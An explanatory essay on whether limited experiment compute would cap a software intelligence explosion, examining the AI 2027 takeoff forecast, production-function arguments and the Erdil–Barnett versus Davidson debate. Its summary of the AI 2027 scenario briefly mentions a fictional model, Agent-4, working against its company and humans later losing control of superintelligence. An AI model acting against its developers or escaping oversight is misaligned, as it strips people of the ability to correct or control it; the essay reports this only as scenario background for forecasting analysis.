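# Whether compute bottlenecks would limit an intelligence explosion, and what that means for the AI 2027 scenario

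## Software progress, compute and the claim at issue

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence, which would begin once AI systems can do the research that makes better AI systems. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

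Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often pointed to hardware, since better chips take a long time to design and manufacture. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of hardware stays the same. This would still need computing power, or compute, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. A compute bottleneck occurs when the supply of compute limits the speed of progress and more or better researchers cannot lift that limit.

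*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of a software intelligence explosion, appeared in April 2025. It was written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In March 2027 its model Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the research coding of the best engineer, but faster and in many copies. By August the company's AI outperforms the best humans at every part of AI research, and in September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4. In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, called "race",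 the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 in November, and by December OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Humans later lose control of it. In the other ending, called "slowdown", they keep control.

The AI 2027 authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster than in their scenario. In a November 2025 note, they added that 2027 had been their most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates had been somewhat later.

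AI 2027 allows nine months to get from superhuman coding to superintelligence, which leaves little time to build data centres, so nearly all of the gain must come from software. Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, describes the usual objection, that compute will keep AI from reaching superintelligence too quickly, and answers that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. The scenario does include a compute bottleneck, so the dispute is over how much it slows progress. Agent-4's copies think at about fifty times human speed, which makes them equivalent to some 15 million researchers, yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold, because OpenBrain is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments".

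### Hardware progress, software progress and effective compute

Hardware progress means using more compute, by spending more or by getting better chips for the same money. Software progress covers more or less everything else. Eth and Davidson include in it the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the choice of data, fine-tuning after the main training run, prompting, and the "scaffolding" that links a model to tools or to other models.

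Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it puts both on one scale. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 arithmetic operations. A year later, its researchers can reach the same capability with a quarter of the operations, so algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. If the company has also tripled its training compute, its effective compute has grown twelvefold, and its new model should be about as good as one trained using the old methods with 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Without the extra compute, effective compute would have grown fourfold.

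Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimate that effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. *AI 2027* attributes roughly half of recent progress to algorithms. Because software and hardware gains multiply, an even split means each contributes a factor of about 3.2 a year. With hardware held fixed, software research would have to go twice as fast to maintain the old overall pace. At ten times its old speed, it would multiply effective compute by 100,000 in a year, if nothing got in the way.

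Algorithmic efficiency is only a rough measure of software progress. Some software advances give a model new abilities, and Eth and Davidson think these have mattered more than savings in compute. They count such an advance as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI systems' total cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. A method's value may also depend on the size of the model, which a single efficiency figure doesn't capture. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, remark that algorithms that are good for a model the size of GPT-2 might be bad for one the size of GPT-4.

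### Where compute can run short

An AI company splits its compute among testing research ideas (experiment compute), training models to deploy (training compute) and running finished models, including any that work as AI researchers (inference compute). In the scenario's June 2027, OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments. The rest goes to training, producing training data and serving customers. A compute shortage would affect each use differently.

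Most of the argument is about experiments. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the scenario's supplement on the speed of progress after the superhuman coder, describes how research teams test ideas. The teams debug an idea in tiny training runs, test it in small ones, scale up the ideas that survive and build the best of them into the main training run. An AI that writes code a hundred times faster shortens the coding, but the teams still have to wait for experiments to finish.

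Eth and Davidson see several ways round the compute shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also experiment on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts, choose experiments better and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Research could also shift towards prompting and scaffolding, which need little compute. Eth and Davidson concede that these workarounds might slow progress. They also worry that fixed hardware would remove a source of new algorithms, because some of the easy discoveries may have come from researchers using growing hardware to search at scales nobody had tried before.

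Compute may also run short when a company trains its next model. A large training run can occupy a big data centre for months, and those months add up if each generation of AI can design only a modestly better successor. Eth and Davidson expect this to slow progress but probably not stop it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. In their example, a thirtyfold gain cuts a two-month run to a third of its length and still leaves a tenfold gain for a bigger model. OpenBrain avoids the problem by giving its existing model near-continuous additional training instead of starting new giant runs.

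A lack of compute to run the AI researchers themselves looks like the mildest of these constraints. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that can train a frontier model can use the same chips to run many copies, probably hundreds of thousands by Eth and Davidson's estimate. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of copies by dividing effective inference compute by the compute needed to run one, so the number rises whenever algorithms improve. But the copies may be slow. If the first systems that match human experts have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this handicap to shrink soon afterwards as efficiency improves.

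### How far researchers can stand in for compute

Whether a growing mass of AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of experiment compute is a question about substitution, and economists have a standard formula for it, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a K^rho + (1 − a) L^rho]^(1/rho)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour, human or artificial, and Y is the effective research effort they yield together. The weight on compute, a, is between 0 and 1. Rho measures how well one input can replace the other, as does the elasticity of substitution, sigma, which equals 1/(1 − rho). When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by sigma per cent.

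When rho is above 0 (sigma above 1), labour can substitute for compute well enough that a company with a fixed stock of chips can raise its research effort without limit by adding researchers. At rho = 0 (sigma = 1), the formula becomes K^a L^(1 − a). Effort still has no ceiling, but it grows more slowly as labour is added. With equal weights, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort.

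When rho is negative (sigma below 1), the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, because raising L to a negative power means dividing by it. Effort then approaches a ceiling that depends on K alone. With rho at −1 and equal weights, that ceiling is only twice the starting level. At that point the researchers have learned all they can from the experiments they have, and another million of them would be waiting for the same results. The ceiling limits the speed of research, so progress continues at up to that speed, and more chips would raise the ceiling in proportion.

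### When progress feeds on itself

Even with a high ceiling on software progress, or none, an intelligence explosion might not happen, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

They explain it with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly the number of papers needed per doubling rises. The table compares two cases, one in which that number triples each time and one in which it grows by half.

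| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if it grows by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the work per doubling triples each time, r is about 0.6 and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If it grows by half, r is about 1.7 and each doubling takes less time. Continued indefinitely, this second case would fit infinitely many doublings into eight months, which is impossible because r must fall as software nears the physical limits of the hardware. The dividing line is r = 1, where the work per doubling grows as fast as the workforce and every doubling takes the same time. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r on fixed hardware is roughly 0.5 to 2, a range that includes values on both sides of that line.

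But the AI researchers in the toy model need no experiments. Suppose instead that the available compute supports only two papers a month, however many researchers there are. In the favourable case, the third doubling then takes 2.25 months instead of 1.1, the fourth takes almost 3.4, and progress slows even though r is well above 1. Whitfill and Wu derive the general result. If sigma is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If sigma equals 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 2 if compute and labour have equal weight. If sigma is below 1, an explosion requires that proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

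These conditions treat experiment compute as a fixed quantity of raw computation. If each doubling of software efficiency also halves the compute an experiment needs, the two papers a month become four, then eight, and the acceleration returns. Alexander's answer to the sceptics relies on this hope, which fails if useful experiments must use a sizeable fraction of the compute in the largest current training run. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective compute for experiments and for training by the same factor, so a company can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before.

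Forecasters who accept much of this framework still make very different predictions. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress on fixed hardware to raise efficiency by at least several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They report that Erdil and Barnett, writing in the same year, doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden place Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast towards the aggressive end of their own range, and give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than that forecast's median.

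## How the AI 2027 takeoff forecast accounts for compute

AI 2027 comes with a numerical forecast of its "takeoff", the period between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario. They assume training compute doesn't grow, so all the progress has to come from software. Compute still affects the result because they try to account for a shortage of experiment compute when they estimate how much AI workers would speed up research.

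### Milestones, multipliers and human-only years

The forecast has four milestones. A company has a superhuman coder once it can use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole research job, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, with both leads measured as ratios. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

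The AI 2027 takeoff forecast gives each milestone a progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks human researchers would need without AI help to match one week of progress with it. The forecast also estimates a human-only time, which is how long the company's human staff would take to reach the next milestone without the AI they had just built. Compute bottlenecks lower the multiplier, and the growing difficulty of new discoveries lengthens the human-only time.

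| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median and 80% interval) | Median date | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 | November 2027 |
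| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of human-only research would take about ten months. But the forecast's simulation raises the multiplier exponentially towards 25. Using only the median estimates, the three gaps then take about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years, so 118 years of human research take about ten months. The simulation, which draws from the full distributions, gives medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years for the separate gaps. The median for all three gaps together is longer than the sum of these medians because the distributions have long tails.

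The human-only times are mostly guesses. For the step from coder to researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25% chance that new training environments would be enough, which would take about two years of human work. They give a 30% chance that the step needs a scientific advance, which would take about five. They give another 30% chance that training compute is too scarce, in which case researchers would first have to make algorithms efficient enough to train the missing skills on existing chips. That would also take about five years.

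The takeoff forecast estimates the next step from the stock of past research. It assumes that the field has accumulated ten years' worth of research when AI matches the company's median researcher, and that humans would need five more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher. Going from 10 to 15 years is 0.58 of a doubling. The step from there to the superintelligent researcher is assumed to be twice as large, so it takes twice as many doublings. That brings the stock to about 34 years, which means humans would need about 19 years for this step. With a first step of one year instead of five, the same formula would give 2.3 years, and with twenty-five it would give almost 400. Nearly all of the interval in the table therefore comes from uncertainty about the length of the first step. These numbers also imply an r of about 4, well above Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2.

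In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland later called the human-only times the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Forecasters from FutureSearch were more cautious than the authors. Four of them estimated that the step from coder to researcher would take 0.55 years, and three estimated that the following step would take a year if the superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027.

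### From a hundredfold speed-up in coding to a fivefold speed-up in research

By definition, a superhuman coder is thirty times faster than the best human coder. Since its copies would also outnumber the human staff and code better than most of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it speeds up coding about a hundredfold. Coding would then take negligible time, but if it had taken up half the research cycle and nothing else changed, research would go only twice as fast. They estimate a larger speedup because they expect fast, abundant coding to change how a company uses its chips.

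| Change | Effect on research speed | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible priorities | 1.5 to 3 | Giving the best team all the compute instead of a fifth now makes it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips wait while it writes code. With near-instant coding it could go about five times faster. |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | Teams look for cheaper versions of each experiment, and the company shifts effort to research that needs little compute, such as elaborate scaffolding. |
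| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | AI agents catch bugs before a run, watch it overnight, stop it once the answer is clear and keep the chips busier. |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | Each run can test more variables or rule out more confounders. |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | Copies of one AI share the same blind spots. |

The product of these estimates is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 and call it a guess. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the five estimates as independent. If today's researchers already get most of what they can from their chips, the first four gains will all be small. The product would be 1.9 if every estimate were at the low end of its range, and 18 if every estimate were at the high end.

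Researchers at AI companies disagree about how much waste could be removed. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) interviewed five current or former employees of leading companies and asked them to imagine thirty copies of everyone at their company, each thinking thirty times faster than a human. This workforce would be much stronger than a superhuman coder because it automates every part of the job. Even so, one researcher expected gains of 30% from bug-free experiments, 15% from better design, 5% from smaller experiments and 20% from better priorities, which multiply to 1.9. Another's answers multiply to about 1.5. A third thought smaller experiments alone would bring a tenfold gain, and better priorities a tenfold to hundredfold gain.

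Multiplying separate gains also tends to overshoot, since savings overlap. For example, catching a bug in an experiment saves no time if a better plan would have dropped that experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed that the interviewees' separate gains multiplied to about 14 on average, while their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland also extended their own list of gains to the superhuman AI researcher and got a 417-fold speed-up, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this also counts against the figure of 5, although they left out any help the coder might give with choosing experiments.

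### Where experiment compute enters the 25-fold figure

Kokotajlo and Lifland used two survey-based methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research, which gave factors of 26 and 24. The calculation that gives 26 starts by accounting for experiment compute. They imagine replacing every researcher at OpenBrain with a digital copy that works thirty times faster, on the same chips. For each hour of their own working time, the copies have a thirtieth of the compute that researchers have now. The speed-up from this replacement is therefore thirty times the fraction of their current pace that researchers could maintain with a thirtieth of the compute.

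The AI 2027 takeoff forecast draws on two informal polls. A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked how much faster people would work with ten times the compute, and the median answer was towards the top of the range from 1.2 to 2 times. A Slack poll asked six AI safety researchers about both ten times the compute and a tenth of it. Their median answers were 1.18 times normal speed with more compute and 0.6 times with less, though the answers for less compute ranged from 0.2 to 1.

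Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that frontier research depends more heavily on compute than these people's work does, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. Extrapolating to a thirtieth of the compute, they got 22% of normal speed, which multiplied by thirty gives a speed-up of about 7. Their formula actually gives 26%, or a 7.8-fold speed-up, but the error changes little. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10, since AI workers don't sleep. Kokotajlo preferred not to extrapolate any further from an answer about a tenth of the compute.

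The figure of 0.4 involves an assumption about how well faster workers can substitute for compute. If every tenfold cut in compute reduces research speed to 0.4 of its previous level, research speed varies with compute to the power of about 0.4 and with worker speed to the power of about 0.6. This is the production function with sigma = 1 and a weight of 0.4 on compute, so research speed has no ceiling as workers get faster. Workers a thousand times faster would speed up research about 63-fold, and workers a million times faster about 4,000-fold.

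The result depends heavily on the poll answer. Workers who are 30 times faster would produce a 14-fold speed-up with the unadjusted 0.6, but less than a threefold speed-up with the lowest answer, 0.2.

One answer about a tenth of the compute also can't show whether there is a ceiling. Suppose that rho is −1 and the weight on compute is one sixth, so that a tenth of the compute again leaves research at 0.4 of normal speed. Workers who are thirty times faster would then speed up research fivefold, not far short of the authors' 7, but no number of workers at any speed could speed it up more than sixfold. The six researchers' Slack answers lean slightly towards such a ceiling. They put research at 0.6 of normal speed with a tenth of the compute and 1.18 times normal speed with ten times as much. Without a ceiling, the second figure should be about 1.7. Six researchers are too few to settle the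 matter.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjust the 7 in three ways. First, they triple it because there are also thirty times as many workers. They assume experiment compute is the bottleneck by this stage, but list what the extra workers could still do, such as putting thirty times as much thought into each experiment or pursuing theory that needs few experiments. In the example with a ceiling of six, all these workers together would add at most 17%. Second, they multiply by 2.5 because every AI is as good as the best human researcher. Third, they roughly halve the result because the AIs are so alike. This gives 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

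The other method starts from the Forethought interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the five researchers' estimates of the overall pace of AI progress as ranging from 1.5 to 20 times the present pace, with an average of about 5. They double this because only about half of current progress comes from software, and multiply by the same 2.5 for quality. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. But the 2.5 comes from a single survey, so an error in it would shift both results in the same direction.

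The interviews also fit poorly with a forecast that holds hardware fixed, because interviewees were asked about a scenario in which compute kept growing at its recent rate. Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog waiting for compute. Another expected the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, but ten years' worth to come only about three times faster. Two of the others expected the speedup to grow over longer stretches of progress.

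The respondents had to imagine a workforce that nobody has seen, and surveys of this kind need careful interpretation even when they ask about tools people already use. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, considers surveys a useful source on AI and productivity but finds it difficult to determine how much they overstate gains compared with experiments.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, reach a similar figure without a survey. They compare three imaginary companies, each with the same total compute to spend:

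- NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and a year to work.
- SlowCorp has 800 researchers, none better than today's median at a frontier company, and one week.
- AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers and fifty years, which stands for AI researchers working fifty times faster than humans.

Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's output. They argue that if losing labour on that scale slows progress so much, gaining it on the same scale should speed progress up by a comparable amount. AutomatedCorp should therefore progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is twenty times.

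The argument assumes that the present balance between researchers and compute is nothing special, and a ceiling would break the symmetry. In the discussion below *Slow corporations*, one reader objected that AI companies have fitted their methods to the present balance, so SlowCorp would flounder partly because those methods no longer suited it, which makes labour look more valuable than it is. Another reader thought the true limit might be the number of near-frontier experiments, which hasn't grown along with total compute. Someone replied that a company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. It would give up perhaps a factor of a thousand in training compute, which they equated with a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

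### Why research taste carries the later multipliers

Beyond the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect limited hardware and waiting times to bring sharply diminishing returns unless AI gets better at choosing experiments. The later multipliers therefore depend on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Someone with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same experiments. Taste acts like extra compute in the production function, so it would raise a ceiling that more labour could only approach.

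Lifland draws the same contrast between coding labour and taste in the AXRP interview. He says that in the authors' later model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold if taste and experiment compute stayed fixed. Fivefold better taste, however, makes every unit of experiment compute worth five times as much.

The forecast's evidence on how much taste varies comes from a small survey of the authors' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, eight of them estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median answer was 6.25, or 3.25 for taste alone. The earlier calculations use 2.5, the square root of 6.25, because the forecast estimates that moving from today's mixed workforce to all-best researchers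 is half of the full step from all-median.

A superintelligent AI researcher is, by definition, two such steps above the best human. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses the figure for taste, 3.25, because engineering would no longer hold research back. Squaring it for the two steps gives roughly 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, the forecast estimates another 1.25 jumps of that size, or about an 18-fold gain, but reduces this to eightfold because of expected diminishing returns, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

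The rise from 25 to 2,000 therefore means that AI researchers learn eighty times as much from each experiment. The multiplier compares AI with humans who have the same chips, so at 2,000, AI researchers would make as much progress from one week of experiments as humans would from 38 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that better experiment selection alone could yield a thousandfold or greater gain over the best humans. They argue that research taste among people has a long upper tail with no sign of flattening. With a thousand or a million times as many people, there might be someone ten times better than today's best researcher, and human brains are only a small sample of possible minds. They call this reasoning highly speculative.

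The Forethought interviewees disagreed about how much could be gained by choosing experiments better. One argued that noisy results limit how skilled anyone can become at choosing experiments, and that studying past experiments gives little guidance about what to try next. Another thought a few experiments are far more useful than the rest, so a researcher who was better at picking them could gain a great deal by running more of them.

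The survey doesn't show which is right, because it measured differences among people and the forecast applies them well beyond the human range. Respondents may also have attributed to taste some achievements that top researchers owe to more compute or better projects. Squaring the gap makes any such error larger. If the true gap in taste were 2 instead of 3.25, the multiplier for the superintelligent researcher would be 100, and with a gap of 1.5 it would be 56.

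### The replies to Amdahl's law and to the primacy of compute

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the time taken by the part of a process that can't go any faster limits the speed-up of the whole. Critics apply this to AI research. If AI can't speed up a task that takes, say, 10% of researchers' time, they argue, research can't go more than ten times faster, however fast everything else becomes.

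Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this assumes researchers will need the same amount of the slow task for each discovery. They imagine an AI that chooses experiments much better than people do but carries them out no faster. If carrying out experiments originally took half of research time, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at a factor of two. But the AI could pass that limit because it would need fewer experiments for each discovery.

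The reply is logically sound, but it means the forecast relies heavily on research taste and careful experimental design. Suppose that waiting for experiments takes half of the research cycle and AI makes everything else instant. To reach a multiplier of 25, AI researchers would have to make each discovery with 12.5 times less experiment time than humans need. For a multiplier of 2,000, they would need 1,000 times less. The takeoff forecast also predicts that synthetic data will ease the slow work of collecting data from people. That may help with language models, but one Forethought interviewee pointed out that fields such as robotics depend on measurements from the physical world.

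The broader objection is that compute drives AI progress and researchers matter much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland break it into several claims: that training compute matters far more than algorithms, that experiment compute matters far more than the number and quality of researchers, that algorithmic progress consists of adapting to ever larger scale, and that algorithms will be close to their limits by the time AI automates research. They agree that compute is important and say they have already accounted for it. Against the stronger claims, they cite the sixfold gap in their survey, the very high pay of top researchers, the steady improvement of models at a fixed amount of compute, and AI workers' advantages in coordination. They also think AI will still be far from the physical limits of learning when it takes over research.

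High pay shows that good researchers are valuable at today's balance of labour and compute, which is compatible with a ceiling. In the example with rho at −1 and a ceiling of six, doubling research labour today would still raise research speed by about 70%, and any company would pay well for that. The survey is better evidence because the authors take it to compare workforces with the same compute, but it is limited by having only eight respondents, all of them friends.

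Models have improved at a fixed cost, which shows that algorithms matter. It doesn't show that algorithms would have improved as quickly without growing experiment compute, because companies were adding chips throughout. The authors also note that some of the improvement comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. The argument that physical limits are far away answers only the claim that algorithms will soon have little room left to improve. None of the replies directly addresses the claim that researchers find new algorithms by adapting to larger scale.

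### What the forecast leaves out

Kokotajlo and Lifland list two omissions, which they attribute to lack of time. One is growth in compute for training and experiments during the takeoff, which makes the forecast slower than the scenario's own assumptions would imply. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, another of the scenario's supplements, expects experiments to take 35% of the leading company's compute by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024, because they become the bottleneck once AI does more of the labour. He keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6%, because running more would leave too little compute for experiments. The company's total compute also grows in his forecast, so experiment compute rises about sixfold between the first and last quarters of 2027. With the exponent of 0.4 implied by the adjusted poll answer, that increase would roughly double the speed of research.

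The simulation also omits uncertainty about the multipliers. It draws the human-only times from wide distributions but fixes the multipliers at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. Its 80% interval for superintelligence, from June 2027 to beyond 2100, therefore doesn't reflect uncertainty about how severely a shortage of experiment compute would slow research. The authors added a note in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and they have since published a new model in which experiment compute is an input.

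## The argument from economics that fixed compute sets a speed limit

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast includes a calculation, based on polls, that implies an elasticity of substitution of 1. At that value, a fixed stock of chips puts no limit on the speed of research. Economists find values below 1 in many other industries, and values below 1 do imply a limit. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used one such estimate, from American factories, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end soon after it began.

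### The comparison with manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett made the argument in early 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Most of the essay is about the wider economy, where they expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary work. But they concede that the feedback loop in AI research might be strong. Epoch AI's earlier work had suggested that, if researcher effort were the only input, a self-sustaining explosion on fixed compute would be about as likely as not. That result assumes that effort alone can improve software by many orders of magnitude, which Erdil and Barnett think is probably wrong.

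In this view, research needs data as well as thought, and in AI the data come from experiments run on chips. If thought and experiments are complements (an elasticity of substitution, sigma, below 1), a growing AI workforce speeds up research only until experiments run short. After that, an AI company needs more chips to speed up further. AI could help increase the supply of chips too, but only if companies had deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond.

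How soon the shortage would matter depends on sigma for AI research, and Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate. They therefore looked at other parts of the economy, where complementary inputs are common. For example, they cite a 2014 paper by the economists Oberfield and Raval for an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. With a value like that, they write, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

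The rest of Erdil and Barnett's evidence is less direct. Of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. That suggests experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well research labour could substitute for them. Better software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have also automated much research work without dramatically accelerating science. This fits the idea that research tasks complement one another, but it doesn't show whether labour and experiments do. Erdil and Barnett admit that all this evidence is low quality, and they don't rule out a sigma of 1 or more in AI research. They conclude only that a software-driven explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

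### How high the ceiling would be

The height of the ceiling follows from the production function, Y = [a K^rho + (1 − a) L^rho]^(1/rho). Measure compute K and labour L so that both equal 1 today, which makes Y equal 1 as well. If K stays at 1, L grows without limit and rho is negative, the labour term vanishes and leaves

maximum Y = a^(1/rho)

With equal weights (a = 0.5), the speed limit is 2^(−1/rho). The table shows research speed relative to today's for different amounts of labour.

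| Sigma | Rho | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.70 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.77 | −0.3 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 6.8 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
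| 1 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Tom Davidson calculates these ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note replying to Erdil and Barnett. He rounds the manufacturing estimate to a rho of −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6, while a sigma of exactly 0.7 gives 5. Both are close to the multiplier that the AI 2027 forecast assigns to the superhuman coder. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of rho range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

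The ceiling also depends on the weight, a. Davidson roughly assumes a weight of 0.5, which means that 1% more compute would speed up today's research by 0.5%. At a sigma of 0.7, a weight of one third would raise the ceiling from 5 to 13, and a weight of two thirds would lower it to 2.6.

A limit on speed doesn't by itself limit how far software can improve, and Davidson couldn't tell how Erdil and Barnett got from 0.7 to "less than an order of magnitude". One way to get there is to assume that discoveries get harder as software improves. At the ceiling, research effort stays at five times today's level. Once each proportional gain in efficiency takes five times as much effort as it does now, progress slows to today's pace. By then efficiency has improved by a factor of 5^r, where r is the return to labour and compute combined. That is fivefold if r is 1, tenfold if r is about 1.4 and 25-fold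 if r is 2. So the claim holds if r is below about 1.4, provided that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need.

### What estimates from other industries can show

Davidson puts little weight on the economic estimates, partly because messy data and many simultaneous changes make them hard to get right. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more.

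If the formula gives labour and capital equal weight, doubling the labour raises output by 38% with a sigma of 0.7 and by 41% with a sigma of 1, a difference that would be easy to miss. With a thousand times the labour, output rises 4.5-fold with a sigma of 0.7 and 32-fold with a sigma of 1. Prices make the two values easier to tell apart. If wages double relative to the price of capital, firms raise their capital per worker by 62% with a sigma of 0.7 and by 100% with a sigma of 1. But this evidence still covers only the range that firms have tried. Davidson adds that, as far as he knows, economists use this formula more for its convenient mathematics than because the data support its exact shape.

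This objection is sound. It makes 0.7 a poor basis for a forecast, but it does not show that the true limit is higher. If the formula is unreliable over several orders of magnitude at a rho of −0.4, it is also unreliable at −0.1, and the real curve could flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

Davidson also argues that estimates of sigma tend to be higher over longer periods, and that a sigma of 1 describes long-run economic growth well. He cites a 2003 explanation by the economist Charles Jones. In the short run, firms can't do much with extra workers because they have only their existing machines. Over time, they invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Similarly, millions of AI researchers might achieve little at first, then reorganise research to make use of so much thinking. Davidson suggests that fast AI systems could do this in days or weeks instead of years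 or decades.

The higher long-run estimates are evidence, but the idea that AI could compress the adjustment into weeks is a guess. New research methods have to be tested, and the tests use scarce chips. Long-run growth is also an imperfect precedent. Capital has usually grown faster than the workforce, which shows that firms can find uses for more and more machines per worker, but a software explosion would require them to find uses for more and more workers per machine.

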